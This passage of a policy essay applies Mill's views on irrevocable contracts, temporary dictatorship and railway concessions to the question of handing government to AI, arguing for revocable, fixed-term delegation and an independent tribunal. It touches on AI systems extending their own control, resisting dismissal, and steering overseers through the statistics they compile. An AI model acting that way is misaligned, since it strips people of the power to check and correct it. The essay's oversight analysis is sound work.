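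The value of being able to withdraw depends especially on what people know. If they could not tell after a year whether the AI was governing well, they would have no reason to dismiss it, because a year of AI rule is worth on average 2 units more than a year of human government. In this calculation, even a perfectly secure right to withdraw would then be worth nothing.

### Where Mill departs from the sum

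By this calculation, a country that could not keep the power to withdraw should still choose a permanent handover, because 20 is more than zero. Mill would object, partly because the gain depends on a probability that nobody can know. If the chance of good rule is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the gain disappears. The table shows how the result changes if *r* is 0.8 and keeping the power to withdraw means giving up 30.

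| Chance that the AI governs well | Permanent handover | AI rule that people can try to end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 51.6 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 33.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.7 | −20 | 14.8 |
| 0.6 | −60 | −3.6 |

At a probability of 0.9 the permanent handover is the better choice, so a country that was justifiably confident in its AI would save money by giving up the power to dismiss it. But it is hard to see what could justify that confidence. Estimating a probability near 0.8 to within five percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, requires about 250 comparable cases, and the first country to hand over its government would have observed none.

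Mill has the same doubt about irrevocable contracts, which people judge before experiencing them. The power to withdraw reduces the loss from such a misjudgment. If the country believes the chance is 0.8 and it is really 0.75, a permanent handover is worth 20 units less than expected, while AI rule that people can try to end is worth about 9 units less.

Mill would also object that the sum values a say in government only as a way to get good results, because he thought that using one's judgment was part of a good life. If losing that say made each good year worth 7 units instead of 10, the permanent handover would be worth −4. A critic who puts welfare first could reply that 3 units is far too much to subtract, and no experiment could settle who is right. The sum also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a large gain for the majority could outweigh the claims of dissenters and children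 who never agreed.

### Temporary dictatorship

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill says he is far from condemning absolute power in the form of a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency. Free nations had sometimes chosen one, he writes, to cure political diseases "which could not be got rid of by less violent means". But he excuses it only if it lasts for a strictly limited time and the dictator uses all his power to remove whatever keeps the nation from enjoying freedom.

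Mill's examples are Solon and Pittacus, two Greek statesmen of the early sixth century BC. The Athenians gave Solon extraordinary powers when debt was driving poor farmers into slavery. He cancelled debts and banned loans secured on the borrower's own person, which ended one form of self-sale, and then went abroad. The people of Mytilene elected Pittacus to rule during a civil conflict, and he gave up power after ten years.

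An AI system could sometimes meet Mill's conditions. Suppose an armed group destroys a country's electoral register and many of its courts, and the surviving members of parliament put an AI in charge of the police and civil service for eighteen months to rebuild the register and organise an election. Using the same powers to shorten hospital waiting lists would not qualify, however much good it did, because waiting lists do not stop a nation from governing itself.

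Mill does not say who should enforce the time limit. Solon and Pittacus gave up power willingly, whereas the expiry date in Germany's Enabling Act was useless once the government controlled the parliament that had to renew it. An eighteen-month limit on the AI's power would therefore mean little unless people could take that power back afterwards. They would also need a way to check that the emergency was over without relying on the AI's reports. Mill's exception supports emergency delegation, even of very great powers, but not an irreversible handover.

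### A rival about to hand over first

Supporters of a handover might say that a country has no real choice if its enemy is about to hand control to an AI. If a neighbour is handing everything to an AI that can plan a military campaign in minutes, a country that would rather keep human government might lose a war by keeping the power to withdraw.

The worked example shows how strong this argument could be. With *r* at 0.8, AI rule that people can try to end is worth 33.2, compared with 20 for a permanent handover. If conquest would mean a loss of 300 units, that advantage disappears once keeping the power to withdraw raises the chance of conquest by about 4 percentage points.

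However, an army's speed depends mainly on whether people must approve each action, and much less on whether they can replace the system next year. A country could let AI systems shoot down missiles without asking anyone, under standing orders that its government reviews every month. This might be dangerous for other reasons, but it would still be delegation. Supporters of a handover have to show that keeping the power to revoke it would lose the war. It might if, for example, only a threat of retaliation that nobody could call off would deter an enemy. But an AI that nobody could call off and that controlled enough force to deter an enemy could also impose its will at home.

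A handover would also give up the self-government it was meant to defend. In early medieval Europe, some free peasants placed themselves under a local lord for protection, and many of their descendants were serfs. The peasants may have chosen the better of two bad futures. A people threatened by a brutal foreign AI might similarly prefer to be ruled by an AI of its own, but it would not govern itself under either.

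The neighbour may be handing over control out of the same fear. If each country would keep human government as long as the other did, they are in the position of Mill's factory workers and would need a treaty with inspections. Such a race is a realistic danger. The 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' study considered competition to deploy AI at the expense of safety one of the most severe AI risks for 2025 to 2030, yet almost none of the large companies studied publicly acknowledged that risk.

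### When refusing also closes off the future

Refusing to hand control to AI can also have irreversible effects. If an AI government would have cured a disease in 2030, someone who dies of it in 2031 gains nothing when the country changes its mind in 2035. The OECD notes that the benefits of a choice, as well as its costs, may be irreversible. When both choices permanently rule something out, option value does not automatically favour the one that looks more cautious.

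The harm from refusing to delegate can also be hard to foresee. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) observes that people usually commit to delegating before they know what problems will arise, and that a more capable agent changes which problems they face. For example, a very capable AI with slightly wrong aims might prevent an epidemic, while a perfectly loyal but weaker one could only help ration hospital beds. The paper concludes that delegating to a somewhat misaligned agent may therefore be worthwhile. This is a good argument against refusing every imperfect AI, but it does not show that delegation should be irrevocable.

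Extinction is the extreme case, because it would end everyone's liberty. Suppose that under human government there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease will kill everyone this century, and that AI rule would reduce the chance to 1 per cent. Mill's purpose argument then counts against refusing the handover as well as against accepting it. As a utilitarian, Mill would have to weigh the danger of refusing against the danger of handing over control, and he could not rule out a handover in advance.

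Even then, supporters would have to explain why the AI could not prevent the disease if people could dismiss it. They might answer that people might dismiss it at the worst moment, for instance by voting to end an unpopular quarantine a week too early. This is the problem Ulysses faced, and it justifies binding people only while the danger lasts and only as far as it requires. If anyone with a small laboratory could make such a disease, the danger might be permanent. A country could then give an AI permanent control of the machines that make DNA and keep everything else under human government. People would lose one option but keep the general power to revise, provided the AI could not extend its own control.

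There might still be a danger so broad that only an AI with complete and permanent power could prevent it. Mill's argument is weakest in this case, and a handover could be justified. But the people who claimed to have found such a danger would often stand to gain from the handover, and nobody could correct the mistake if they were wrong. They would need to show, with evidence their opponents could check, that every revocable arrangement would fail.

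### Mill's terms for long engagements

In most cases, then, the practical question is how to delegate without losing the power to withdraw. Mill suggests an answer in the *Principles of Political Economy*. He says the law should refuse to recognise permanent or long-term engagements when they impose obligations that the person making them cannot competently judge. If the law does recognise such an engagement, it should take "every possible security" that people enter it with foresight and deliberation. Since the parties cannot revoke the engagement themselves, the law should release them if they make a sufficient case "before an impartial authority". Mill had marriage in mind, so applying these terms to AI is a reconstruction.

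Mill applies his rule against obligations that people cannot judge to engagements they cannot easily leave. Without that limit, the rule might forbid almost any use of AI, since nobody fully understands even today's models. A ministry that hires an AI system for one year can learn from that year and stop. If it instead signs a thirty-year contract under which each new model automatically replaces the last, it is agreeing to be governed by systems that nobody has built. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). By Mill's standard, the ministry should judge each major new model before giving it the old one's authority.

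Foresight would require officials to plan the exit before they signed. They could publish what it would cost to stop using the system after one, five and ten years, and who would do the work instead. Deliberation could mean two votes with an election between them. Officials could also try the system in half the country's regions while staff kept deciding cases in the rest. This would provide a fair comparison and leave people who still knew how to do the work.

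### Concessions with ownership reserved

In his discussion of railways and canals, Mill sets out conditions for handing over control, which his remarks on marriage lack. These services are practical monopolies, and he thought that a state that gave one to a private company without conditions was doing much the same as letting the company tax the public as it pleased. He accepted such concessions for a limited time, but he wanted the state to keep either a reversionary property in the works, so that they returned to it at the end, or the right to set maximum fares and change them from time to time. He also thought the state could own a railway without running it.

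A government could similarly let a company's AI decide benefit claims for five years, on condition that the case files, the rules the system applied and any model trained on public records belonged to the public. It could also limit what the system decided during the term, for example by reserving fines above a certain amount for human officials, and lower that amount if problems appeared.

Ownership alone might not preserve the power to withdraw. Tran (2026) writes in *Who Can Change Course?* that an essential public service leaving its cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large sets of data, replace its identity checks and monitoring, rebuild its customised models and retrain its staff. A state can therefore keep full legal authority over such a service and still have no practicable way to change supplier. Tran calls the feasible alternatives that remain after a commitment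 "retained option value". Tran also finds that published national statistics largely fail to measure whether exit is feasible, so governments may not know how much of this value they have left.

A fixed term forces someone to ask whether an AI should keep its authority, but it also matters what happens if nobody answers. Mill noticed that shareholders almost always had full power to remove a company's directors but hardly ever used it unless the directors were flagrantly incompetent. Removing directors took effort, and they stayed if shareholders did nothing. An AI's authority should therefore end on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it, much like Ten's renewable slavery contract. A renewal vote is also better evidence than silence that people still want the arrangement, provided they have a workable alternative.

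European law handles delegation to human officials differently. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, gives the European Commission certain powers, for five years at a time, to supplement or amend the Act's rules. The Commission must report on these powers at least nine months before each period ends, and the powers renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Parliament and the Council can also revoke them at any time. Automatic renewal is less dangerous here than it would be for an AI government, because the two institutions can do without the Commission's new rules and can still pass laws.

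Under fixed terms, a supplier that may lose its contract after two years will invest less, and staff who have to prepare a review every year may begin to copy out the last one. A review may also come too early to show the harm. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a learner who passes a varying share of a task to AI. Delegation can improve results at first and later leave them worse than if the learner had never used AI. The better the AI, the later this can happen. A review after five years might therefore find only gains, even though people's own skill had been lower from the start than it would have been without AI. The model assumes that people could eventually overtake the AI by practising, which may not be true of the most capable systems. But a society that might one day have to do without AI needs to know how good its people are, even if the AI is better.

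### Keeping people able to do the work

When Mill's railway returns to the state, the track and stations come with it, and the drivers will probably work for the new owner. An AI supplier that leaves takes its workforce with it. A government that kept ownership of everything else could be left with ten million case files and nobody able to read them.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) observes that human ability has option value when it lets people respond to something unexpected. It also describes how people can lose that ability through a series of reasonable decisions. It makes sense each time to give a task to whoever does it better, but together these decisions widen the skill gap that the next decision depends on.

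The same paper gives an example in which two ways of learning leave people with the same unaided accuracy, 68 per cent, but able to catch different numbers of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 20 of every 100 claims wrong. One team of caseworkers correctly decides 18 of those 20 and 50 of the other 80, while a second team correctly decides 4 of the 20 and 64 of the 80. Both teams score 68, but only the first is much use as a check on the AI. A test of human skill should therefore include cases that the AI gets wrong.

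People can maintain their skill by deciding a random sample of cases without AI help. If the benefits office decides ten million claims a year, it might reserve one in twenty, or 500,000, for its caseworkers. A caseworker who decides twenty claims a day for 220 days gets through 4,400 a year, so this would take about 114 people. Deciding all the claims would take about 2,300. The smaller group could not run the whole office, but it could preserve the knowledge and train others. The office could also use the sample to measure how well people do without AI.

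Skill at a task is not quite enough to keep the power to withdraw. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes a broader ability to refuse automation, leave a workflow and rebuild a practice when dependence becomes harmful. A caseworker who can decide a claim might not know how to organise an office, set its priorities or explain its decisions to an angry public. Some organisations already pay to keep skills they rarely need. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

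### Release by a body that does not depend on the AI

A legislature that can end a delegation at any time may still fail to act, perhaps because the supplier employs many voters or because ministers do not want to admit a mistake. Mill's impartial authority could help. Claimants, caseworkers or a regional government could bring evidence that a delegation was going badly, and a court or special tribunal could end it early. Unlike Mill's version, this body would add to people's own power to revoke the arrangement rather than replace it.

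Legal independence would not make such a body impartial. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites the distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A tribunal might have the formal right to end an AI's authority but learn about its performance only from statistics the AI had compiled. The tribunal would need to collect some evidence itself, for instance by reopening a few thousand claims each year and interviewing the claimants. It would also need its own records and technical staff, and a way to make the police and the banks carry out its orders.

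The education of the tribunal's judges matters too. Mill wanted the state to make sure children were educated but opposed giving it complete control over what they learned. A government that can shape people's opinions from their youth, he wrote, "can do with them whatever it pleases". If a single AI system had taught all the judges, they might be unable to imagine a reason to dismiss it. The tribunal could use AI tools, preferably from a different supplier, but it should be able to reach its most important decisions without them.

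A tribunal with this power might end a useful system because of one shocking case, or because of pressure from officials who wanted their jobs back. The legislature should therefore be able to restart the delegation after a public debate.

### Present rules

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed of the current rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

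These rules do not yet apply. In July 2026, the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. For systems built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

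Article 14 protects people's ability to stop a system, but not their ability to manage without it. It sets no fixed term, requires no vote to renew, and does not require organisations to keep people who can do the work without AI. Other parts of the Act cover skills. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), organisations using high-risk systems must still meet specific requirements on competence and training, although the EU has relaxed its general duty to teach staff about AI. But someone may be competent to supervise an AI without being able to do its work. The minister in the benefits office could comply with Article 14 and find, after stopping the system, that nobody could decide a claim. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, where a narrow delegation could most easily turn into general control.

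Britain has proposed a broader principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree to it on 30 November 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to reach a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under its four guardrails, AI would do what people want, and people could tell when it was going wrong and step in; developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts could check how developers managed those risks; and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good.

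The principle would rule out a handover but leave countries free to delegate, so it removes one option to protect the others. An agreement might also give rival countries some of the assurance they need to avoid a race. But the guardrails do not cover fixed terms, renewal or human replacements, and the independent experts would examine developers, not governments that had come to depend on AI. The AI Security Institute has yet to publish the standards that countries will discuss, which could fill some of these gaps. For now the Compact binds nobody, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law.

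RAND's advice on maintaining human skill comes closest to what Mill's terms require. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and suggest that governments consider a minimum level of human participation in democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to preserve the means of deliberating together, since trained staff are of little use if nobody can agree on what they should do. The advice is voluntary and does not include an expiry date for a delegation or a body with the power to end one.

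Britain has a chance to try such a test. Burnham said AI tools had probably assisted a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and he asked the department for an expert-led review with lessons for the rest of government. The reviewers could find out how many claims the department's staff could decide in a week with every automated system switched off.
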